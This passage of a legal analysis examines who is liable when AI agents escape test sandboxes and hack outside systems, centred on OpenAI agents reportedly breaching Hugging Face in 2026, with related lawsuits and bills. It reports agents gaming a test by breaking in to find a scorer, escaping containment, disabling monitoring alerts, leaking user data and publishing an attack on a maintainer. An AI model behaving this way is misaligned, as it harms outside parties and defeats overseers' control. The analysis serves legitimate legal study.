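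Only the intent requirement protects the user from liability. If Congress removed it and kept the Ninth Circuit's approach to attribution, she would be liable even though she knew the least about the risk and could do the least to prevent it. Any rule that drops intent therefore has to specify who is liable for what the agent does.

A court would have good reason not to extend the ruling that far. Perplexity argued that any intent to enter Amazon's protected pages belonged to the user, because the Assistant acted at the user's direction. A provider could not honestly make that argument about a break-in the user never asked for. But the provider did not ask for it either, so a judge would have to choose between two parties who both say that the agent acted on its own. ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Amazon Injunction* notes that the records of what happened may be split among the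 user's device, the user's account and the provider. A user can show what she typed, but she may need the provider's records to show why the agent did something else.

The ruling helps a company much less in the laboratory test. OpenAI developed the agents that attacked Hugging Face, ran them and set their task, so if an agent is a tool, OpenAI was its only user. The hired testing firm and the independent researcher are also users, and under the ruling's logic they are the ones who access whatever their agents enter. A company that supplied the model to either of them could cite Perplexity in its defence, more convincingly if the agent ran on the user's own machines.

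### Answering for someone else's wrong

The law can hold a defendant liable for someone else's act. Under vicarious liability, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the delivery firm pays even if it hired a good driver, trained him well and told him never to run a red light.

The limit is the scope of employment, meaning the work the employee does for the employer and conduct closely connected to it. The classic statement is in the English case *Joel v. Morison* (1834), which distinguished a servant who takes a detour while on his master's business from one who is on a "frolic of his own". The delivery firm is liable if its driver makes a small detour to buy lunch and hits someone on the way back to his route. It is probably not liable if he takes the van to the seaside for the weekend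 and hits someone there.

The agents' conduct at Hugging Face was closer to a detour, because they were trying to pass a test OpenAI had set and acted during that test. An employee who cheats to reach a target set by the boss is usually still acting as an employee. OpenAI could reasonably reply that cheating defeated the purpose of a test meant to measure ability, so the agents were not serving the company at all. The Australian breach is an easier case because the agent was doing the research task OpenAI had given it.

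A more basic problem is that vicarious liability requires a wrongdoer. The delivery firm is liable because its driver, a person with a duty to be careful, was careless. Wu cites the standard summary of US agency law, which treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", with no legal capacity to hold rights or owe duties. An AI agent that owes no duties cannot breach one, so the company has no wrong to answer for. A legislature could make companies liable for their agents as if the agents were employees. Without such a law, a court could treat what the agent did as the company's own act, as it would if the company had used any other tool. The company would then be the one that entered the computer, but the court would still have to decide what the company knew.

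Even with such a law, someone would have to decide who the agent's employer is. The ordinary customer chooses the goal, but the provider trained the agent and chose its safeguards, so the customer is more like someone who hires a plumber than like the plumber's boss. People who hire an independent contractor are not normally liable for the contractor's carelessness, partly because they do not control how the contractor does the work. On that analogy, the provider would be liable for what the agent does. A company that configures an agent, gives it credentials and runs it all day looks more like an employer.

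### Replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee"

Paul Ohm suggests rereading the incident reports with "OpenAI employee" in place of "AI agent". The substitution is persuasive because it supplies a wrongdoer, and Ohm goes on to argue for strict liability. If 700 employees had broken into another company to improve their scores on an internal test, nobody would accept that the employer had no part in it just because it never told them to. Under US federal law, a company can be convicted of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company forbade the conduct. What those employees knew would also count as the company's knowledge, so OpenAI would have known on 11 July that it was inside Hugging Face.

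The comparison holds for the conduct and for OpenAI's power over the agents, since OpenAI assigned the work, supplied the computers and could have stopped the run. But OpenAI bears more responsibility than an employer in one respect, because an employer hires people whose characters are already formed, whereas OpenAI trained one of the two models to be persistent and ran both without the safeguards built into its products.

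Ohm's substitution of "employee" for "AI agent" fails on the mental state. In the employee case, the company's guilt derives from that of the employee, who can know that an entry is unauthorized and can go to prison for it. The substitution therefore adds a guilty mind that the original reports did not contain. The agents' notes would be damning if a person had written them, but it is disputed whether such text shows that a model knows something in the sense that matters to criminal law, and no statute or court has settled the question. At the appeal hearing in Amazon's case, according to a news report on Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The panel eventually answered that the Assistant is a tool, which suggests that a federal court would not accept Ohm's substitution as a legal argument under the CFAA.

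It is also unclear who the employee would be. The 700 agents were separate runs of two models, and only some of them noted doubts. A prosecutor could convict a company by proving one human employee's guilt, but with agents she would first have to say whether the guilty party was a run, a model or the whole group.

Congress could amend the CFAA so that an agent's access and knowledge count as those of the company running it. Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, told Johnson that it is unclear whether amending the law would help, because such laws are supposed to be technology-neutral. His point has some force, since a special rule for AI agents would have to define them, and the definition would soon be outdated. But employer liability is also a special rule for one kind of relationship, and it has lasted.

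### California's bar on blaming the AI

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to lawsuits against a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Those verbs cover developers, deployers and ordinary customers. The section does not assign responsibility to any one of them, so it would not have stopped Perplexity from winning by blaming the user rather than the Assistant. It does prevent a defendant from blaming the software and leaving the court with no person to hold responsible.

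The section does not relieve plaintiffs of proving knowledge where the law requires it. It bars a company from defending itself by arguing that the act was the agent's and not its own. A company that argues nobody there knew is instead denying something the plaintiff has to prove. The two arguments rest on much the same facts, and plaintiffs will no doubt call the second a disguised version of the first. The better reading keeps them separate, because a rule about which defences are available would be a strange way to remove the mental-state requirement from every civil claim that has one. Those claims include ones under California's hacking law, which requires that the defendant acted "knowingly".

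### The LASST suit

A pending lawsuit may test this. On 29 September 2026 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this seems to be the first public case to try to hold an AI developer responsible for damage done by agents it had lost control of. Hugging Face did not join the suit. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action.

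The complaint, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 of the Penal Code by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission or causing others to access them. It also alleges that OpenAI took data and introduced a "computer contaminant". LASST uses section 1714.46 to preempt the argument that the agents did the hacking, and the complaint states that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents."

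LASST has two ways to prove knowledge. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges both that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The first route is close to Ohm's substitution. A court would have to accept that an agent can know something and that its knowledge counts as the company's, and section 1714.46 provides for neither. The second route is conventional and depends on what the staff knew or deliberately avoided learning.

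LASST bases the second route on what happened before the attack. The complaint alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and took administrator control of a shared software tool on 26 June, before OpenAI restarted the tests in July. If staff understood those events at the time, the events are strong evidence that OpenAI knew its agents could escape. They are weaker evidence that anyone knew the agents would enter Hugging Face, and none of the allegations reported so far names a person who did.

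The words "cause to be accessed" still give LASST an easier path than Amazon had. The Ninth Circuit read section 502 as applying to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access, and it found that in Amazon's case this person was the user. No outside user was involved at OpenAI. A California court also does not have to follow a federal court's reading of state law.

Because LASST was not the victim of the break-in, it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff that has suffered its own injury challenge a business practice that violates some other law. LASST says its staff spent "dozens of hours of work" briefing regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack, time they would have spent on other projects. The claim is plausible because California's highest court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can sue over staff time diverted in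 this way, if the work served its existing mission and was not preparation for the lawsuit. But section 1714.46 concerns AI alleged to have harmed the plaintiff, and OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed Hugging Face and that LASST merely chose to respond.

OpenAI calls the attack a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". The court had issued no reported ruling by early December 2026.

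LASST does not ask for damages, which private plaintiffs cannot get under the Unfair Competition Law. It wants its legal fees and an injunction that would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorization, whether directly or through agents that it develops, deploys, modifies or uses. Whitmer told Lotz he hopes such an order would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop AI. If OpenAI broke the order, it would risk contempt of court, a stronger threat than another lawsuit. But the order would carry over the word "knowingly" from the hacking law, so if agents escaped again and nobody at OpenAI noticed, the company might not have broken it, unless the court treated the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's.

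## Recklessness, negligence and foreseeable harm

LASST has to prove that OpenAI knew about the break-in or deliberately avoided knowing. Most US proposals for dealing with unintended intrusions would require less than that, but would still make companies pay only if they were reckless or negligent. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, as when a driver sees a red light and gambles that nothing is coming. Negligence means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take, whether or not one noticed the risk, as when a daydreaming driver never sees the light.

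A laboratory engineer is reckless if they learn that agents have reached the internet, understand the danger and let the test continue. If nobody learned of it because nobody had set up an alert, the company may be negligent, since a reasonable laboratory would have had one. Outsiders struggle to prove recklessness because it depends on what people at the company were thinking, whereas negligence depends mostly on what they did.

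### Where the proposals stand

*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) describes a core dispute over whether companies should be strictly liable for harm their agents cause or liable only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Bills in Congress lean towards reasonable precautions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The bill's test for developers is "failure to exercise reasonable care", as quoted in a Reason article (2025) that attacks the bill as bad for American AI.

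*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), a Semafor article, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI makers. Hugging Face was such a third party because it was outside OpenAI's test. But a bill can make suing easier in many ways, so that aim alone does not determine the standard of fault.

LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Paul Ohm recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected to an AI cyber incident. Nobody has reported an injury from the 2026 intrusions, so he may not want strict liability for most of them.

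### What a company should have seen coming

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised the danger beforehand, even without being able to predict the details. A firm that leaves a chemical store unlocked can foresee that a teenager might get in without knowing which one. Likewise, the harm in OpenAI's case would be foreseeable if a reasonable developer would have recognised that agents trained to persist at hacking might attack somebody outside the test, even if the developer could not have predicted that they would search Hugging Face for clues about a scorer.

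Lawyers consulted for the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expect most civil suits to rest on negligence, and think more frequent incidents would make foreseeability easier to argue. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Alston & Bird told clients that agents were turning theoretical misuse into "foreseeable legal exposure". Meta disclosed similar behaviour in August. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* counts four cases at Anthropic and notes that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May during testing. It also cites an Axios report that companies and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of incidents in which models misbehaved, though probably few were break-ins.

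An incident makes the next one more foreseeable only once somebody could know about it. OpenAI could not have learned from the intrusions by Anthropic's models before the Hugging Face attack, because Anthropic discovered them only afterward, although the earliest dated from April. It did have its own warnings from May and June. A laboratory that runs a similar test in December 2026 can learn from all these incidents and warnings.

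This gives companies a reason to regret being candid. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic could no longer honestly say that it knew of no intrusions. A recklessness standard makes this worse, because the plaintiff has to prove awareness, and a company that never looks may never become aware. Not looking is less of a defence under negligence, since a court can ask whether a reasonable laboratory would have looked.

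### Risky agents without intentions

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued for objective standards before any of these attacks. An objective standard compares what people did with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what they were thinking.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) start from the premise that AI programs, at least those of the time, do not have intentions as humans do. If liability depends on intention, a company could escape it by giving software the work that employees used to do. Ayres and Balkin think that nobody should owe less care because they replaced a human agent with an AI. They place responsibility on the people who choose to use the programs and so create the risk, not on the programs themselves.

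Their last premise is that the best reasons to consider a defendant's state of mind are to protect human liberty and to avoid deterring people from innocent or valuable activity. Software has no liberty to protect and cannot be deterred by a lawsuit.

They conclude that courts should presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They also argue that where the law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness when a human acts, the people who design, maintain and implement an AI program should have to act reasonably. This standard would apply to a company that trains or supervises a program carelessly, or that hosts one for others when a reasonable person would know it may cause harm.

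Ayres and Balkin discuss defamation and copyright, not hacking. For copyright, they suggest a safe harbour under which a company that took reasonable steps, such as filtering out long copied passages, would keep its defence even if some copying still occurred.

The premise about liberty is weakest when the argument is applied to hacking, because a lawsuit can frighten the security researcher who runs an agent, even though it cannot frighten the agent. Ayres and Balkin accept that human users have intentions and say that ordinary rules should mostly apply to them, but they also expect users to take reasonable steps to check what a program produces. The independent researcher whose agent copied a customer database might fail such a test.

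Their rule would also treat an agent's honest mistake more severely than an employee's. A human tester who attacked a company without knowing it existed, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did, would probably not have broken hacking law, but under an objective standard, Anthropic would be liable if it had set up the test carelessly. That seems right if Anthropic pays for the damage, but much harder to defend if an engineer goes to prison.

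In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) challenge the premise that agents lack intentions. They cite experiments in which agents persisted in goals and developed their own strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional. They do not think this requires making AI systems legal persons. Treating agents' conduct as intentional could have serious consequences for a company in OpenAI's position, because it could expose the company to liability under laws that carelessness alone does not violate.

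### What counts as reasonable containment

The main objection to this is that courts have no settled standard of reasonable containment for AI agents. A judge can consult engineering codes to decide whether a bridge was safe, but has no comparable guide to whether a laboratory must cut every network connection or may keep a filtered one, or to how many people should watch 1,200 agents. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate what such systems will do. Two juries could reach opposite verdicts on the same sandbox, and a company trying to obey the law could not tell which to expect.

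The objection is weaker for the incidents that have happened. A jury does not need an engineering code to decide whether a laboratory should check that a supposedly isolated test is isolated. Anthropic's test was not isolated. The lack of a standard would matter more if a laboratory had checked the isolation and monitored the test but still lost control.

Congress could also have a federal agency write the standard. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards for deploying agents securely. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), these should cover how organisations verify what agents do on their systems. This focus suits a business running an agent on its own network better than a laboratory whose agents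 escape.

Negligence claims may also fail because of the kind of harm involved. The rule Ayres and Balkin cite, from a standard summary of US tort law, imposes a duty of care on people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. The agents at Hugging Face copied files and credentials, and the company's obvious loss was the cost of cleaning up. US courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a victim could prove that a laboratory was careless and still recover nothing.

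### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced this bill on 1 October 2026 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) says the bill has been introduced, while LaCasse describes a plan to introduce it.

According to the fullest account of the bill, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026, in Chinese), it would amend the CFAA to make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

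An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. It is unclear whether "recklessly" describes the operator or the agent. If the operator has to know what the agent will do, the rule adds little to existing law and would rarely apply to an unintended intrusion. The rule makes more sense if it covers an operator who is aware of a serious risk and runs the agent anyway. That reading matches Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), which reports that Hawley wanted users to be liable for reckless deployment.

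A developer would be liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that its agent was able to hack. Almost every developer would meet the knowledge condition. OpenAI, for example, was testing its agent's ability to hack, so it could hardly deny knowing of it. In practice, liability would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, even the first time an agent escaped.

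The bill would let the US attorney general and the state attorneys general prosecute operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit CFAA offences. Federal prosecutors bring CFAA charges now, and Justice Department policy is to decline cases of good-faith security research. That policy does not bind the states, so researchers who rely on it would also have to consider how fifty state attorneys general view their work.

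It is less clear how victims would sue. The CFAA already allows suits over violations but bars suits over negligent software design, which is close to what the rule for developers describes. Unless the bill changes that bar, a developer could argue that only prosecutors may enforce the rule. Ohm suggested at the Senate hearing that Congress add an express right for consumers to sue developers and deployers for damage and loss from an agent's attack.

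Press accounts give no figures for the penalties, but Murphy said that executives could face prison. If the new offences used the CFAA's existing penalty scale, the maximum could range from one year for a basic offence to ten or more for serious damage, depending on where Congress placed them.

### Is "should have known" a negligence crime?

Hawley told the hearing that companies should answer for products made in a "reckless kind of way". But the bill's test is reportedly met by a developer that either knew or should have known of the risk. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, which a developer that merely should have known did not have, so the bill would make negligence enough for a crime.

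Negligence is an ordinary basis for damages, but critics object to punishing people for it, because a careless person did not choose to do wrong and may not have realised there was a choice to make. They also fear that prosecutors will judge ordinary work with hindsight. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), a federal appeals court held that ordinary negligence was enough to convict a railway supervisor under the Clean Water Act after a worker on his project ruptured an oil pipeline with an excavator. The supervisor was off duty and at home when it happened, and his sentence included six months in prison. An engineer in charge of an AI agent's sandbox could easily be in a similar position.

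Criminal negligence often requires a gross departure from reasonable care, which would protect people who made ordinary mistakes. The reported wording, "reasonable safeguards", does not set that higher standard.

In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Darryl Slabe (2026), a researcher on AI liability, proposes an offence that a company commits when an AI system it developed and deployed, including for internal use, causes harm above a set threshold. The company avoids conviction if it proves that it took reasonable precautions. He models the offence on a British one of failing to prevent fraud, and calls it in substance a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed.

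Reversing the burden makes sense when the company has nearly all the evidence, as OpenAI did. Slabe's offence also fits the laboratory test without covering independent researchers or ordinary customers, who did not develop the model. His claim that a responsible laboratory would have little to worry about is less convincing, because without a standard of containment the laboratory cannot be sure a court would agree that it was responsible. He points to workplace manslaughter laws in Australia, under which officers can face up to 25 years in prison for negligence. Those laws apply when a worker has died, whereas the Hawley-Murphy bill would apply when data is damaged or stolen.

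### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, in the first state lawsuit that directly tests whether a company should have foreseen an attack like the Hugging Face one. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had opened an investigation after that attack, now says it was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

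The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably and sometimes destructively, deliberately removed their safeguards for testing, and put them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Attorney General also alleges that staff then "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. Ignoring the signs suggests recklessness, but if staff missed them, California can show at most negligence.

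California also cites OpenAI's own public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. A general warning is weak evidence that a particular sandbox would fail. The alleged admission that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing is stronger, but only losses before the attack could have put the company on notice. A court would want to see the dates, which the complaint's introduction does not give, and California says OpenAI has refused to give details of the full set of incidents.

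The state has two legal theories. The first is public nuisance, which covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with a community's health, safety or comfort. Traditional examples are polluting a river or blocking a road, but California courts have applied it more broadly. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies over lead paint that they or their predecessors had promoted for use in homes, knowing it was dangerous. That may be why the complaint accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing models without adequate safeguards. It is also much easier to prove that OpenAI knew a model was dangerous than that it knew the model was inside Hugging Face.

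Nuisance law deals mainly with continuing dangers, and the attack ended in July. California argues that OpenAI's agents have since turned up in other intrusions and still threaten any computer connected to the internet. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That helps the state, because monitoring cannot reliably contain agents that can disable it.

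California's other theory is unfair competition, which under state law covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta says OpenAI's promises about safety were misleading. To win on that theory, he would need to show that OpenAI described its safeguards inaccurately, not that its agents were likely to attack anyone.

The state is seeking civil penalties, the profits from the practices it calls risky, and an order that OpenAI change its practices. Unfair competition penalties run up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as a violation. Penalties for eighty escapes would total at most $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the court counted every user who received a misleading promise, the total could be enormous. The order matters more, because it could require the company to contain its agents better before anyone else suffers a loss.

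OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Disclosures by Anthropic, Google and Meta confirm that the problem is industry-wide. This helps OpenAI if nobody knows how to do better, but it also makes the danger more foreseeable, and a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tug company lost coal barges in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tugs did not carry radios, but the court held the company liable anyway, reasoning that an entire trade may lag behind in adopting an available precaution.

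### The first attack and the fifth

If a laboratory's agents attack an outsider without precedent or earlier warning, the laboratory is probably not reckless, because nobody there was aware of a serious risk that agents would leave the test. It could still be negligent. It built agents to hack, removed their safeguards and left them some route to the internet, so a court might well decide that it should have checked the route more carefully. The chance of an intrusion in any one run may be tiny, but the court would consider the whole programme of tests, and checking takes little effort.

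OpenAI's position in July was worse because it had restarted its tests despite the warnings of May and June. The case for negligence is strong. Recklessness depends on whether the people who decided to restart understood those warnings, and OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not. Even proof of recklessness would not be enough under the current CFAA, which also requires intentional access. A statute like the Hawley-Murphy bill would have to remove that requirement.

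By the fifth attack, the laboratory cannot plausibly say that it was unaware of the risk. If it has changed nothing, it is negligent and almost certainly reckless, even if a court rejects the claim that repetition amounts to knowledge. If the previous four attacks all happened at other companies through faults that this laboratory does not share, they are weaker evidence against the laboratory than four escapes from its own sandbox would be.

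But the laboratory may have learned from all four. It may have cut its agents off from the internet, hired people to watch them and brought in outsiders to test the sandbox, and an agent may still have escaped through a flaw that nobody had found. An escape of this kind was foreseeable, but the laboratory took reasonable care. It is therefore neither reckless nor negligent, and the fifth victim has to bear its own losses.

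## Strict liability and the forms it could take

Strict liability would make the laboratory compensate that fifth victim. Under this standard, whoever causes harm owes compensation even if they did not intend it and took every reasonable precaution, so a court need not decide what the staff knew or how good the sandbox was. Unlike vicarious liability, it does not require that anyone did wrong.

Under strict liability, the victim still has to prove that the defendant caused a loss the law compensates. The loss must also come from the danger that led judges or legislators to adopt the strict rule. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), a logging company's blasting frightened mink on a farm more than two miles away, and the mothers killed their young. Firms that use explosives normally pay for the damage whatever care they took, but Washington's highest court did not hold this company liable, because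 the risk of frightening mink is not what makes blasting unusually dangerous. Likewise, a strict rule for agents that can hack would cover break-ins but not everything an agent does wrong. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) describes a coding agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The rule would not cover that attack, so the maintainer would need another legal claim.

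A victim's own carelessness can also reduce the damages it recovers. Many US courts would award less to a breached company that had ignored a known flaw for a year.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

In the English case *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and failed to block them properly. When the reservoir filled, water ran through the shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The owner lost even though he had not been careless himself. The judges held that someone who brings onto his land a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must keep it in at his own risk. The House of Lords limited the rule to unusual uses of land.

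In Rylands v Fletcher, the House of Lords held a mill owner liable, though he had not been negligent himself, when water from his reservoir escaped through old mine shafts that nobody had blocked and flooded a neighbour's mine. An AI laboratory whose agents leave a sandbox through a gap nobody blocked is in a similar position. But English courts have since confined the rule to harm to land, so a company whose files the agents copied could not use it in England.

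US judges developed a broader version. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set it out in its Restatements of tort law, which courts often follow but need not. Section 520 of the Second Restatement lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous.

| Factor | Laboratory test | Hired tester |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm to people, land or belongings | Very low per run, judging by Anthropic's review | Possibly higher per run, since the agent always works on a live network |
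| Likelihood that the harm will be great | Modest so far, but an agent could reach a hospital | Depends on whose system the agent enters |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Disputed, since the 2026 escapes look avoidable | Care removes most of it: the firm can list the client's machines and block the rest |
| Few people carry on the activity | True of a handful of laboratories | Less true, because many firms sell such tests |
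| Activity does not suit the place | Means little on the internet | Means little on the internet |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Doubtful, because the tests measure dangerous abilities | Doubtful, because clients pay for the tests to become safer |

No single factor decides whether strict liability applies, but many judges give most weight to whether reasonable care can remove the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked a toxic chemical at a rail yard near Chicago, and the clean-up cost nearly $1 million. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because the leak probably came from careless maintenance or inspection, which negligence law handles well enough. A judge who followed Posner would also apply negligence law to the misunderstanding that connected Anthropic's test to the internet.

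A careful laboratory whose agent escaped anyway is a better target for a strict liability claim than a careless one. Its evidence of good precautions would defeat a negligence claim, but that evidence would also help the victim argue that precautions cannot remove the risk.

Section 20 of the Third Restatement has only two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Physical harm means injury to a person or damage to land or tangible property, which excludes the copied code and stolen credentials of 2026. LawAI reports that OpenAI has also admitted that its agents leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users, a serious breach of privacy but not a physical harm. At the Senate hearing in September, Roll Call reports, Hawley imagined agents that crash a hospital's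 emergency room or shut down a bank. Harm to the hospital's patients might count as physical harm, but the bank customers' loss of access to their money would not.

A victim could argue that corrupted data is damaged property. Courts have mostly considered this question in insurance disputes, and they disagree. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona treated computers that lost their programming in a power cut as physically damaged, but in 2003 a federal appeals court held that damage to software was not damage to tangible property. The argument is harder to make for copied data, because the owner still has it. Without physical damage, the victim faces the economic-loss rule, which generally bars claims for purely financial loss and also obstructs negligence suits. California's highest court applied the rule in 2019 to businesses that lost customers when a leaking gas well near Los Angeles drove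 thousands of residents from their homes.

The condition that an activity not be in common usage could become harder to meet as agents spread. The Institute's commentary treats supplying electricity as a common activity, even though only a few companies do it, because wires run to nearly every building. A developer could make the same argument about AI agents once they are in most browsers and offices. The victim would answer that the relevant activity is running an agent that was trained to hack and has its safeguards turned off, which hardly anyone does. Whether the condition is met will probably depend on which description the judge accepts.

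Livestock are a closer analogy to AI agents than reservoirs are, because animals can wander off without being told to. In much of the United States, owners must pay for the damage their straying livestock do to a neighbour's land, even if they had a good fence. This rule gives judges a respectable precedent for treating agents the same way, but it too covers only physical harm.

A legislature can remove these obstacles by statute. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state bill that would make frontier AI developers, the makers of the most advanced models, strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. According to the institute's summary, the bill would also void contracts that make others cover a frontier developer's liability. The bill would not have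 helped Hugging Face, because cleaning up after a data breach is not a catastrophe.

The hired tester would probably not be strictly liable under any of these versions, because testing a client's defences is an ordinary business service and a firm that checks addresses carefully can avoid most mistakes. The outsider whose system the agent entered would have to prove negligence.

### Product liability

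Product liability makes the maker of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, including injuries to bystanders. The victim must prove that the product was defective, but not that the maker was careless.

Product liability is stricter for some kinds of defect than for others. If one bottle in a million explodes because its glass was flawed, the maker is liable no matter how good its factory is. If every bottle has the same weak neck, the design is at fault, and most US courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury, which is close to asking whether the designer was careless. All copies of an AI model are the same, so an agent's intrusion into the wrong system looks more like the result of a design defect. A victim could argue that an agent that ignores its instructions departs from its intended design, as the flawed bottle does, but few courts have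 had reason to consider this argument.

Product liability applies to AI agents only if judges accept that software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot app after a teenage user's suicide, but only for defects in the app itself, not for the ideas it expressed.

In the hired tester case, a fairly obvious alternative design is for the agent to check every address against a list of the client's machines before attacking it. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that includes such checks and a log for investigators to use afterwards. If the agent had the right list but attacked a machine that wasn't on it, Yao would call this autonomous drift and apply strict product liability or the rules on straying employees. If the firm typed in the wrong address and the agent attacked it as instructed, the agent was closer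 to a plain tool, and the outsider would have a better claim against the firm than against the developer.

In Congress, the AI LEAD Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025) takes the same route. It gives a victim four grounds for holding a developer liable. Two of them, careless design and careless warnings, depend on whether the developer took reasonable care. A developer is also liable if its product breaks an express promise, or if the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous when sold or distributed. Liability for such a defect is strict, so it applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care".

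Strict liability would not work well for the laboratory test. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never for sale, so it is unclear at what point a court would judge its condition. GPT-5.6 Sol was for sale, but with safeguards that the test version lacked.

It works better when a tester hires or buys a finished agent, because the developer would then normally pay. The tester would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it contrary to its intended use. Using a hacking agent to hack is not misuse, but removing its safeguards might count as substantial modification. A tester could also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the reach of US courts. Firms that build their tools on a foreign company's freely downloadable model could therefore owe whatever the absent developer would have owed.

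It is unclear whether a breached company could sue under the bill. The bill refers to harm to businesses and defines a claimant as any "person", which includes companies. A Senate Judiciary Committee summary also describes suits by "private actors". But the section that creates the right to sue lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, and it provides for damages "on behalf of individuals". A judge could read the bill either way, and the sponsors could resolve the ambiguity with a one-word change.

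The bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even if the harm came earlier, so it could cover the 2026 attacks. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a state alternative that would treat frontier models as products and list factors for deciding whether a model is defective, such as how well the developer could control it and how thoroughly the developer tested it before release.

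The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. To help victims prove their claims, courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. Some countries may let a developer avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this defence is harder to make after the disclosures of 2026.

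A breached company cannot itself claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. They can recover for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, but not for property or data used only for work. Suppose the hired tester's agent strays into a hosting company's server and wipes it. A customer who kept family photographs there could claim against the agent's developer if the agent was defective, but neither the hosting company nor a business that stored its accounts on the same machine could. If the agent copied the photographs without deleting them, the customer would probably recover nothing, because the directive does not compensate loss of privacy alone. The directive also does not cover the laboratory test, because a company that runs its own unreleased model has not put a product on the market.

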